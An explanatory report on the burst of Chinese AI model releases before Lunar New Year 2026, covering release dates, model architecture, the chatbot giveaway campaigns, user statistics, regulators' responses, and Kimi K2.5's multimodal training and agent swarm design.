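# The Chinese AI Model Releases Around Lunar New Year 2026

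## The releases of January and February 2026, and the terms needed to follow them

In the three weeks before the Lunar New Year of 17 February 2026, Chinese companies released more than a dozen artificial intelligence models. The best known were Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, Zhipu's GLM-5, MiniMax's M2.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 and Seedance 2.0. Seedance generates video. The others are large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They can use this ability to answer questions, write software or operate other programs. Nearly all the releases came before 15 February, the official start of Spring Festival, which is the holiday around the Lunar New Year and the longest in China.

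Most of the developers also made their language models open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists ten main open-weight releases between 27 January and 17 February, eight of them from Chinese developers. DeepSeek, the company that had made Chinese open-weight models famous a year earlier, had no release on the list. The industry expected its next large model, V4, but on 18 February ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026) reported that there was still nothing official.

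### DeepSeek at the 2025 holiday

DeepSeek released a language model called V3 in December 2024. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* calls V3 a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its date, and cites DeepSeek's claim to have trained it for $5.576 million. Raschka points out that V3 found wide attention and use only after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3 and trained it to write out long reasoning before it answers.

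The reaction to DeepSeek's model coincided with Lunar New Year 2025. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's US store. Trilogy AI's *The Resurgence of US Open LLMs* (2025) reports that shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use for training, fell 17% in a single day. Investors had assumed that a model of this class would cost far more to build, and DeepSeek had built one despite US export controls on advanced chips.

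Larger Chinese companies were not ready to respond to DeepSeek. Alibaba responded first, with a model called Qwen 2.5-Max. Harici's *Chinese tech rivals ready second wave of AI models* (2026) reports that within days of the DeepSeek app passing ChatGPT, the search company Baidu and other large firms began to open parts of their own systems. This was a bigger change for Baidu, because its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued that closed models would define the market. The large firms also competed harder for leading researchers. A year later, the same companies had models ready, partly to avoid being caught unprepared over the holiday again.

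### The companies and what they released

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since 8 January 2026. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, listed in Hong Kong the same month. It runs the video tool Hailuo AI and Talkie, an app in which people chat with fictional characters. Moonshot AI is a start-up best known for its chatbot, Kimi. ByteDance owns TikTok and operates Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, develops the Qwen models and sells access to them through its cloud business. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is a subsidiary of a hedge fund controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, so it has no outside investors pressing it for revenue.

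The table gives the date on which each model became generally available.

| Date (2026) | Developer | Model | Type | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Language model that also takes images and video | Open |
| 1 February | StepFun | Step 3.5 Flash | Language model | Open |
| 3 February | Alibaba | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Language model for programming | Open |
| 5 February | Kuaishou | Kling 3.0 | Video and image generator | Closed |
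| 11 February | Zhipu | GLM-5 | Language model, text only | Open |
| 12 February | MiniMax | M2.5 | Language model | Open |
| 12 February | ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 | Video generator with sound | Closed |
| 13 February | Nanbeige | Nanbeige 4.1 3B | Small language model | Open |
| 13 February | Ant Group | Ring-2.5-1T | Language model for long reasoning | Open |
| 14 February | ByteDance | Doubao 2.0 (Seed 2.0) | Family of language models that also take images and video | Closed |
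| 16 February | Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | Language models that also take images and video | One open, one closed |
| 16 February | Ant Group | Ling-2.5-1T | Language model | Open |

The Standard listed several smaller launches from the last week before the holiday. On 10 February Tencent released HY-1.8B-2Bit, a language model compressed to fit on a mobile phone, and the robotics start-up Dexmal showed DM0, a model for controlling robots. The next day iFlytek released Spark X2, trained entirely on Chinese-made chips, and NetEase Youdao launched LobsterAI, an assistant that carries out tasks on the user's computer. ByteDance released an image generator, Seedream 5.0 Lite, on 13 February. The season arguably started before Kimi K2.5, since The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* also lists Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking as recent releases.

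Some of these releases would have happened without the holiday. MiniMax had released M2, M2.1 and M2.5 within three and a half months, and Zhipu released GLM-5 seven weeks after its previous model, GLM-4.7. The pace has not slowed since, and by July 2026 Zhipu had reached GLM-5.2.

### Which dates are right

Sources differ by as much as five days on when the main models were released. Most of the large gaps come from limited tests that ran before the public release. If those tests are excluded, the dates differ by about a day.

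Seedance 2.0 is the clearest example of a model with more than one reported release date. Trivium China's *ByteDance's seedance 2.0 sets a new bar in AI video* (2026) reported that ByteDance gave it to a limited group of users over the weekend of 7 and 8 February. Their clips spread quickly, and Asia Society's *China 5* dates the release to 7 February. ByteDance's own *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) dates the launch to 12 February.

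Zhipu tested GLM-5 under the false name Pony Alpha. The free model appeared on 6 February, with no stated developer, on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to models from many companies. It processed more than 40 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) on its first day. Users guessed that it was DeepSeek's V4, or a version of Grok or Claude, until they found that its replies to certain prompts identified it as GLM, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026). Zhipu confirmed in a post of 12 February that Pony Alpha was GLM-5, according to GMT8 Press (2026).

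That post is also one reason sources give two release dates for GLM-5. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026) places the official release on Thursday 12 February, but Reuters reported it on Wednesday the 11th, quoting the company's press statement. The weight repository on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, also dates from the 11th. The 11th is the better date for the model, and the 12th is the date of the Chinese announcement.

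MiniMax made M2.5 available on its overseas agent website on the evening of 11 February. SemiAnalysis established that the company's announcement and the weights repository both date from 12 February. Some sources give 13 February, which is the date of later news stories such as Shah (2026), *MiniMax unveils M2.5 model to rival Anthropic, OpenAI*.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* gives 27 January as the model's official release date. ChinaTalk and a listing by NVIDIA (2026) give 26 January, which the listing uses for the upload on Hugging Face. Time zones may account for the difference, since Beijing is thirteen hours ahead of New York in winter. They could also explain why Raschka dates Qwen 3.5 to 15 February and Alibaba (2026) dates it to the 16th.

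The release date of Doubao 2.0 is a little less certain. ChinaTalk gives 13 February, while ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) is dated 14 February. ByteDance must have edited that announcement later, because it cites a leaderboard position from 16 February, but the company's own date still seems the safer choice. The weights of Ant Group's Ring-2.5-1T were available on 13 February, according to GMT8 Press, and the company's Ling-2.5-1T followed on Lunar New Year's Eve, 16 February.

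### Tokens, parameters and experts

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are often parts of words, and developers charge for its use by the token. It produces one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. The context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's own output. GLM-5 has a window of about 200,000 tokens. In the week before the holiday, DeepSeek raised its chatbot's window from 128,000 tokens to one million, enough for a book-length text.

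Almost every large open-weight model of 2025 and 2026 is a mixture of experts, as ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* explains. A language model is a stack of blocks, and each token passes through all of them. Inside a block, an attention layer identifies which earlier tokens matter for the current one, and a second layer then processes the result. In a mixture of experts, this second layer consists of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small router in front of them scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few that score highest.

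This is why such models have two sizes. Total parameters are all the numbers the model stores, and active parameters are the ones it uses for a single token. GLM-5 has 256 experts and 744 billion total parameters, of which 40 billion, or about 5%, are active, according to Zeng, Lv, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5*. A conventional model of the same total size would use all 744 billion for every token, which would take roughly eighteen times as much arithmetic.

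This design reduces computation but not memory use. The router may select any expert for the next token, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory. At two bytes per parameter, 744 billion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes. Willison's *GLM-5* (2026) likewise reports a size of 1.51 terabytes on Hugging Face. Even at one byte per parameter, the model needs at least eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips.

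Anyone may legally download and run GLM-5, which Zhipu published under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. But most people will still use it as they would a closed model, through an app or an API (an interface by which other programs send requests to the developer's servers). In practice, open weights benefit both companies that can host a model themselves and rival laboratories. Moonshot based its K2 models on DeepSeek's published architecture, and Zhipu built DeepSeek's attention method into GLM-5. Two of the main releases therefore used DeepSeek's designs, although DeepSeek had no major release of its own in time for the holiday. Developers usually call these models "open-source", although most of the training data stays private. The strongest Chinese video generators, including Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, are closed.

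### Agents and how developers train them

Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot all presented their new models mainly as agents. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools. To fix a bug, for example, it might search the files, read some of them, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again. The model itself only produces text, so a surrounding program, called a scaffold, gives it instructions and a list of tools, runs the commands it writes, and returns the results.

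The choice of scaffold affects how well the same model performs. MiniMax ran M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults in which a fix counts if it passes the project's tests. M2.5 solved 80.2% with Claude Code, the coding tool of the US company Anthropic, as its scaffold. It solved 79.7% with Droid and 76.1% with OpenCode. This four-point spread is about as large as many of the gaps between competing models.

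Agents also use far more text than chatbots do. M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per SWE-bench Verified task, although its context window holds fewer than 200,000. The total can exceed the window because a scaffold typically resends the record of the work so far to the model at every step, and those tokens are counted each time.

Models are trained for this kind of work in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text (28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5). It gains knowledge and fluency but little practice at completing tasks. It gets that practice through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a test or another model scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's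 outputs and the results of its tool calls.

Each task needs an environment in which the model can act, such as a copy of a software project with its tests. MiniMax says it has built hundreds of thousands of these and turned most of the tasks its own staff perform into training environments. Long tasks are the hardest to train on because a trajectory may contain hundreds of steps but receive only one score at the end, so it is unclear which steps led to that score.

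## Why companies and regulators act around the Lunar New Year

AI models can be trained at any time of year, so training methods don't explain why so many Chinese companies released models in the same three weeks. Journalists and analysts have proposed several reasons, but most are inferences from the release dates or from what the companies stood to gain. The reports that make these inferences quote no executive on the choice of date.

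### A deadline and an audience

The simplest reason is that staff go home for the holiday, which in 2026 lasted nine days, from 15 to 23 February. ChinaTalk writes that Chinese technology companies treat the start of the holiday like a product-launch deadline. Most of the release dates fit this, but Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 on New Year's Eve and several smaller versions on 23 February, the last day of the holiday, according to NetEase's *大模型长假静悄悄* (roughly "A quiet long holiday for large models", 2026). Alibaba had also released Qwen 2.5-Max on New Year's Eve in 2025, so a company can evidently have engineers work over the holiday if it wants to.

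The holiday also brings a large audience. Asia Society calls it the most valuable window for China's technology firms, because hundreds of millions of people travel, shop and spend hours on their phones. The firms want to become people's default "entry point", the app they open first to search, shop or book something. This explains the timing of a chatbot or a video generator better than that of a model for programmers. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026) reports that MiniMax, for example, earned 70% of its 2025 revenue outside China. Most of those customers were not on holiday.

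People may also show an app to their relatives during family visits, though the evidence for this is indirect. *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that the large companies wanted to reach older people and residents of smaller cities, who had been slower to take up new technology. Tencent found that 49% of the people who joined its holiday promotion lived in third-tier cities or lower, in the informal ranking of Chinese cities by size and wealth. Wang (2026), writing for Alibaba in *Qwen App's CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders*, reports that nearly half the orders in a similar promotion came from counties and rural areas, and that about 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase through the company's Qwen app.

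Nobody measured whether younger people taught their parents to use a chatbot over the holiday. The figures would fit that explanation, but Alibaba was also paying users to invite others, which could also explain them. A large part of China's population lives in counties and rural areas, so their share of nearly half is not obviously unusual.

Stock listings could have influenced when Zhipu and MiniMax released their models. Both had been public companies for about five weeks, and their volatile shares gave them a reason to keep investors supplied with news. But Moonshot and ByteDance, which had no listed shares, released their models in the same weeks.

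### How fear of a rival can bring every release forward

Reporters most often attribute the timing to the memory of DeepSeek's success in 2025. *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'* (Baptista, 2026) describes the release of Doubao 2.0 ahead of DeepSeek's next model as "likely aimed" at preventing a repeat. This is a reporter's judgement, but it is plausible because DeepSeek had caught both ByteDance and Alibaba off guard.

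This fear can change every company's release date even if none of them benefits. Suppose two companies compete for 10 units of attention. Each can release its model before the holiday, or wait a month and finish it properly. Releasing early reduces a company's result by 2 units because the model is less polished. If both release at the same time, they split the attention equally. If only one releases early, it gets 9 units and the other gets 1. The table gives one company's result after any reduction for releasing early.

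| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Company releases early** | 3 | 7 |
| **Company waits** | 1 | 5 |

The company does better by releasing early whatever the rival does. It gets 3 units instead of 1 if the rival also releases early, and 7 instead of 5 if the rival waits. The rival reasons in the same way, so both release early and get 3 units each, although both would have got 5 if they had waited. The mere possibility of a rival release can have this effect, which is why an expected DeepSeek model could affect other companies' plans without ever appearing.

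The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If a crowded week were so noisy that a company gained nothing by releasing early, a company that expected a crowd would do better to wait. ChinaTalk complained that the noise before the holiday made it hard to see what mattered. The argument also assumes that companies can move their release dates, which they can do only within limits. Zhipu clearly had some freedom, because the public had been using GLM-5 under the name Pony Alpha for five days before the company released it. But a model that needs another two months of training cannot be ready for the holiday, whatever rivals are doing.

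### The giveaway campaigns

The largest companies also used money to compete for users. Chinese families traditionally give cash in red envelopes at the New Year, and Tencent added a digital version to its messaging app, WeChat, in 2014. People had to link a bank card to withdraw the money, so the feature brought WeChat's payment service millions of customers. George Chen, an analyst at the Asia Group, saw the 2026 campaigns as a repeat of the promotional fight between Alibaba's and Tencent's payment apps a decade earlier. He said in Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026) that the earlier fight had sped up the growth of Chinese e-commerce.

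Baidu started first, on 26 January, with a cash giveaway of 500 million yuan (about $72 million). The giveaway ran through its main app and its Ernie chatbot until 12 March, according to Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), which summarises a review by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Baidu also sponsored AI features for the New Year gala of Beijing's television station.

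Tencent followed on 1 February with 1 billion yuan for users of its chatbot, Yuanbao. Users entered lucky draws for cash and could earn more draws by completing tasks such as generating an image. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Pledges $432 Million in Lunar New Year AI Subsidy War* (2026) reports that Tencent advertised in the countryside with loudspeaker trucks and slogans painted on walls. The campaign spread through links on WeChat until 4 February, when WeChat blocked them, even though Tencent owns both apps. Tencent then replaced the links with passwords. Tencent says users made more than 3.6 billion draws.

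Alibaba pledged the most, 3 billion yuan, and launched its campaign on 6 February. Anyone who updated the Qwen app or invited a new user received a voucher for 25 yuan (about $3.60), enough for a milk tea at any of more than 300,000 shops. When a user asked for a drink, Qwen suggested some from nearby shops. The user chose one and paid with one tap through Alipay, Alibaba's payment service, which also supplied the delivery address. Alibaba wanted people to get used to buying things through a chatbot, and it extended the offer to groceries, cinema tickets, flights and hotels.

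Qwen received five million orders in the first five hours and ten million within nine. The orders overwhelmed the app's systems, and some tea shops could not keep up, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). WeChat blocked Qwen's links too, citing its rules against rewarding people for sharing.

ByteDance had become the exclusive AI cloud partner of the Spring Festival Gala, which families across the country watch on China Central Television (CCTV) on New Year's Eve, and at first it announced no cash giveaway. From 13 to 16 February it added a draw for red envelopes of up to 8,888 yuan and for 100,000 prizes, including robots and drones. On the evening of the gala, Doubao handled 1.9 billion interactions.

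Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu announced budgets totaling 4.5 billion yuan, or about $650 million. Morgan Stanley estimated that these three companies and ByteDance together spent more than 8 billion yuan. Most of the difference comes from two assumptions. The bank multiplied Alibaba's roughly 200 million orders by 25 yuan to get 5 billion, which assumes every order used a full voucher. It also valued ByteDance's prizes at about 1.5 billion yuan, an average of 15,000 yuan each, which is high for a list that included smart speakers. The true total is probably between the two figures.

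Some reports give sums about ten times too large. Chinascope's *Massive Lunar New Year Promotions Boost Chinese AI Apps* (2026), for example, describes Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as investing "tens of billions of yuan". This may be a translation error. Large sums in Chinese are counted in units of 100 million (*yi*), so Alibaba's pledge of 3 billion yuan was 30 *yi*, which is easy to misread as 30 billion.

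Alibaba counted more than 120 million orders through Qwen from 6 to 11 February, or about 20 million a day. By 23 February the total was nearly 200 million, so the pace over the next twelve days fell to about 7 million a day. Drinks made up a large part of the total, at 102 million cups. The Hangzhou government's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026) estimates that one in ten people in China tried Qwen, which is consistent with Alibaba's figure of 130 million shoppers.

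The campaigns did not depend on the new models. Qwen's promotion ran on the older Qwen3 model for its first ten days, and Tencent's marketing for Yuanbao relied heavily on DeepSeek's model. Only ByteDance closely tied its campaign to a new model, releasing Doubao 2.0 two days before the gala.

### How many people used the chatbots, and how many stayed

All the large chatbots gained users, but the two firms with the most detailed estimates, QuestMobile and AICPB (a site that tracks Chinese chatbots), disagree about how many. The QuestMobile figures are from Wallstreetcn, except the lower starting figure for Qwen, which is from Baptista. The AICPB figures are from Pan and Goh's report for Reuters.

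| Daily users | QuestMobile, before | QuestMobile, peak | AICPB, early February | AICPB, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 84 million | 144.5 million (16 February) | about 25 million | over 100 million (16 February) |
| Qwen | 7 or 17 million | 73.5 million (7 February) | under 10 million | 30 million (16 February) |
| Yuanbao | 7 million | 40.5 million (16 February) | 20 million | 50 million (16 February) |

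Both firms put Doubao first. They disagree most about Qwen, which comes second in QuestMobile's figures and last in AICPB's. Alibaba has not published a daily user figure, but its order count allows a rough check. QuestMobile estimated that 14.8 million people took part in Qwen's promotion on the first day and 19.7 million on the second, close to the average of 20 million orders a day. In AICPB's figures, Qwen never had more than 30 million daily users, so there would have been at least two orders for every three users. That is possible if many people ordered more than once, but QuestMobile's figures fit the order count better.

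For Yuanbao, however, AICPB's peak is closer to Tencent's claim of more than 50 million. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026) cites a third data company, MoonFox, which also ranked Yuanbao second, behind Doubao.

Baidu gained much less. It announced that monthly users of its Ernie assistant had quadrupled, but in QuestMobile's data the separate Ernie app peaked at only 826,000 daily users. Both figures can be right, since Baidu also offers the assistant inside its main app.

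The new users did not spend long in the apps. Average daily time per person in Qwen fell from 6.3 minutes before the campaign to 3 minutes in the week of 16 February, which suggests that many people opened it, ordered a drink and left. In Doubao it fell only from 10.2 to 8.7 minutes. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver who normally used Doubao, told Michigan Public that he had used Qwen only once, for the free tea.

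Daily use of all three leading apps fell after New Year's Eve. Yuanbao lost the most and was soon close to its earlier level, while Doubao kept some of its gain. Qwen retained users best in both sets of data. AICPB counted 22 million daily Qwen users on 21 February, more than double the level before the campaign. But Alibaba had extended its vouchers to 28 February and then to 3 March, so people still had a reason to open the app when both firms measured retention. Morgan Stanley makes the same reservation.

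Chinascope gives a much lower figure, with only 12% to 13% of users remaining after 30 days. Its source is a late February *Epoch Times* article, published fewer than 30 days after Tencent and Alibaba started their campaigns, so the figure cannot describe the people who joined because of those campaigns. Michigan Public reported at the end of March that daily use had dropped back since the holiday, but gave no numbers.

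### What the regulators did

Two regulators acted in the last days before the holiday. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition and pricing law, met seven platform companies on Friday 13 February and published a statement the next day. *China market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions* (Cheng, 2026) lists them as Alibaba, ByteDance's Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, JD, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale. The regulator told them to comply with the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce, and to end "cutthroat competition". The phrase is a common translation of *neijuan* (involution), which in Chinese policy means rivalry that destroys profits without producing anything new. Caixin Global's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026) reports that new compliance rules on exclusivity deals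 and below-cost pricing came out at the same time.

AI was only part of the regulator's concern. JD and Meituan took no part in the main chatbot giveaways, and officials had opposed price wars for months. The meeting did not stop the giveaways. ByteDance's draw continued until 16 February, and Alibaba extended its vouchers after the warning. On the 16th, Table.Media's *Subsidy battle* (2026) concluded that Beijing was letting the companies continue for now.

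In one of two announcements on 12 February, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said it had punished 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against AI-generated content without labels. TechNode (2026) lists invented stories, impersonations of public figures and fabricated incidents among the violations. Labels had been compulsory since 1 September 2025, and *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) calls this the first major enforcement action the regulator had disclosed since then.

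The other announcement began a month-long internet clean-up for Spring Festival. Asia Business Daily (2026) lists its four targets as incitement of negative emotions, low-quality AI content, false information and illegal activity. The regulator counted messages that promote staying single or childless as harmful.

ChinaTalk argues that regulators have learned to act when attention is at its peak. The evidence for this varies between the three actions. The market regulator's meeting looks like a reaction, since it came a week after Alibaba's giveaway overwhelmed tea shops, and ChinaTalk itself describes the warning as a response to the campaigns. The clean-up is an annual routine. *Monthlong online safety campaign kicks off* (China Daily, 2025) describes one that the regulator behind it began nine days before the 2025 holiday. That regulator does choose the season for its audience, but it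 seems to do so to police what people see during the holiday. *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the 2026 campaign concentrated on the services people use most at that time.

ChinaTalk's explanation fits the labelling penalties best. The rules were already five months old and the regulator could have published its results in any week, but it did so on the day ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0. However, the date is the only evidence of a motive.

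Enforcement also grew after the holiday. By early March, authorities had removed nearly 40,000 accounts and 708,000 posts, according to OECD's *AI Algorithms Used for Content Suppression and Low-Quality Content Cleanup in China* (2026). Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the internet regulator opened a four-month campaign against harmful AI content on 30 April. By September, OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) put the total for a nationwide campaign at 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. These figures may overlap and cover different campaigns, but the action in February was clearly much smaller than what followed.

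### Bursts of releases without a holiday

Chinese developers also released major models close together later in the year, which suggests that the holiday was not the main reason for the bunching. Bloomberg's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* (2026) counts five major Chinese models in eight weeks between June and early August: Zhipu's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Four of these developers had also released a main model before the Lunar New Year. Bloomberg attributes the pace to competition within China, which had shortened developers' release schedules.

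On Friday, 31 July, DeepSeek opened a public test of V4-Flash to outside developers, MiniMax released a video model called H3, and ByteDance released Seedance 2.5. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the economist Hu Qimu, who called this "no coincidence" and credited years of accumulated work. That work could explain why the companies had good models by then, but it hardly explains why all three acted on the same day.

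Several Chinese companies also released open models within a few weeks of each other in July 2025. February 2026 was busy outside China too. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex among that month's releases, and neither company had a Spring Festival deadline.

Some bunching would happen by chance. A company that releases a model every seven weeks, the gap between Zhipu's last two, has a 43% chance of releasing one in any given three-week period, so a single release in that period could easily be a coincidence. But if Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba all released models at that rate and chose their dates independently, the chance of all five releasing one in a given three-week period would be only about 1.4%. Their dates were therefore probably connected. The holiday may not be the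 reason, though, because companies that watch one another closely will bunch their releases at any time of year.

Chinese developers also released several models around National Day in 2025, a week-long holiday that begins on 1 October. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September, Zhipu released GLM-4.6 a day later, and Alibaba published two more Qwen models on 4 October. In 2026 there were almost no releases. MiniMax released a preview of M3.1-Flash on 27 September, but NetEase found no major release from the other main developers during the holiday itself, although users were waiting for DeepSeek V4.1 Pro and Doubao 2.2. Some people were still working, since DeepSeek updated its software for running agents on 3 October.

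A long break alone therefore does not produce a burst of releases. Spring Festival also has the gala, the custom of giving money and, since 2025, the memory of DeepSeek. These explain the giveaways well, along with ByteDance's decision to release Doubao 2.0 two days before the gala. The holiday probably shifted the release dates of Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and M2.5, which were aimed largely at programmers, by days or weeks.

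## Kimi K2.5: joint training on text and images, and work divided among agents

Kimi K2.5 was the first of the main models to appear before the holiday. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, handled only text and worked on one step at a time. K2.5 also takes images and video, and it can divide a task among up to 100 agents that work simultaneously. Moonshot added both abilities by training K2 further.

### Adding images to a text model

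Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion total parameters, of which 32 billion are active. It has 384 experts and uses eight of them for each token. Moonshot AI trained K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text. To make K2.5, Moonshot took a version of K2 from near the end of that training and continued training it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text, images and video.

A separate network called MoonViT-3D prepares images for the language model. It has 400 million parameters, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model*. It cuts each image into small patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch. A small connecting network then converts these lists into the form the language model uses for text. For video, MoonViT-3D processes up to four consecutive frames together and averages the results, so a video four times as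 long fits into the same context window of about 256,000 tokens.

Moonshot first trained the image network on pictures and videos paired with captions and other text. This stage used about a trillion tokens but little computation, because Moonshot attached the network to a language model of only 16 billion parameters. It then connected the network to K2 and trained the two together on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. A shorter final stage used long documents and videos to extend the sequences to 262,000 tokens.

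Moonshot AI published the model as a 595-gigabyte download, a little over half a byte per parameter. GLM-5 has fewer parameters but takes up about two and a half times as much space. The licence is MIT with one added condition. Companies whose products have more than 100 million monthly users or earn more than $20 million a month must display the name "Kimi K2.5" in the product.

### When to add the images

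Developers have usually trained a model on text first and added images late, in large amounts. Moonshot compared this with two earlier starting points, keeping the total number of image and text tokens the same, with images making up a tenth of all tokens in each case. Images present from the start could be 10% of the mixture throughout, while images added after 80% of training had to make up half of the remaining tokens.

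| | From the start, 10% images | After half the training, 20% images | After 80% of the training, 50% images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual knowledge | 25.8 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Visual reasoning | 43.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 |
| Reading text in images | 65.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| Text knowledge | 45.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| Text reasoning | 58.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| Code | 24.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Adding images early gave the best result in every category except text reasoning, where it was 0.1 points behind. Its advantage over adding them late was largest in visual reasoning, at 4.8 points, and smaller on text. Moonshot found that when it added images later, the model's text ability dropped at first and then recovered. It attributes the drop to the sudden change in data, which disrupted what the model had learned about language.

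Moonshot reports only one result for each schedule, and the differences on text are small enough that repeated runs might change some of them. The experiment also can't separate the effect of timing from that of proportion, because a later start requires a higher share of images.

K2.5 itself did not follow the best-performing schedule. K2 had already trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens of text, about half of the combined total, before it received any images. This is closest to the middle column of the table. Moonshot's description of K2.5 as mixing text and images at a constant ratio throughout can only refer to the second 15 trillion tokens. Moonshot presumably didn't add images earlier because of the cost, since that would have meant training a trillion-parameter model again from the beginning.

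### Visual skills from text examples

Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model on examples of good answers before they begin reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces sometimes. A newly pre-trained model does not normally use tools to examine a picture, so developers have written examples of this by hand. These examples tend to cover only simple operations such as cropping or rotating.

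Moonshot fine-tuned K2.5 on text examples alone, an approach it calls zero-vision fine-tuning. The model learned to write and run Python code and could then apply that skill to images. In one Moonshot demonstration, the finished K2.5 received a drawing of a maze. It converted the drawing to black and white to separate walls from paths, estimated where the start and end were, and ran a standard path-finding algorithm, which returned a route of 3,288 points. Asked what share of a pie chart was green or blue, it counted the pixels of each colour and answered 54.1%.

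Moonshot reports that adding image examples at this stage gave much worse results on visual tasks, but publishes no figures for the comparison. It suggests that its image examples may not have been good enough. If so, text-only fine-tuning may work better than adding mediocre image examples, but not better than adding good ones.

The fine-tuned model still sometimes ignored images. Moonshot corrected this with reinforcement learning on tasks that the model could not solve without using the image, such as counting objects, reading charts, and answering science questions that depend on a diagram. The reward depended on the task. In counting, for example, it fell as the answer got further from the true number.

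This visual training also raised scores on tests that contain no images. Scores rose from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; and from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents. Moonshot says the scores rose because counting and reading from images made the model more reliable on text questions that require similar work.

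The 2.1-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to only about four questions, because the test has 198. The 1.7-point gain on MMLU-Pro is less likely to be chance, because it amounts to about 200 of roughly 12,000 questions. But Moonshot did not compare visual training with an equal amount of extra reinforcement learning on text, so the scores show only that visual training did not harm these text skills, not that the images caused the improvement.

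Because of this result, Moonshot organised the rest of the reinforcement learning by ability, such as reasoning, coding or working as an agent, rather than by type of input. Each group of tasks included both text and images.

Moonshot also developed a method called Toggle for shortening the model's reasoning. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the model gets credit for a correct answer only if it stays within a token budget, which Moonshot derives from the lengths of earlier correct answers to the same problem. The budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. The second phase has no budget. Moonshot had found that models trained only under tight limits could not make use of more tokens when a hard problem required them. On K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning version of K2, Toggle shortened output by 25% to 30% with little loss of accuracy.

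### How an agent swarm works

A single agent performs its steps in sequence, so a task with ten times as many steps takes roughly ten times as long. Its context window also fills up during a long task, such as the survey of a hundred companies that Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* gives as an example. The scaffold eventually has to summarise or delete earlier work to make room, and the model reasons less well about material no longer in its context.

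With Agent Swarm, one copy of the model acts as an orchestrator, which plans the work and assigns it to subagents. Besides the usual search and browsing tools, the orchestrator has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and written instructions, and another that gives a subagent a task. The subagents work at the same time, each with its own context window, and each sends back a single message when it finishes. The orchestrator's window therefore fills with their conclusions instead of every web page they opened. According to Moonshot AI, a swarm can have up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls.

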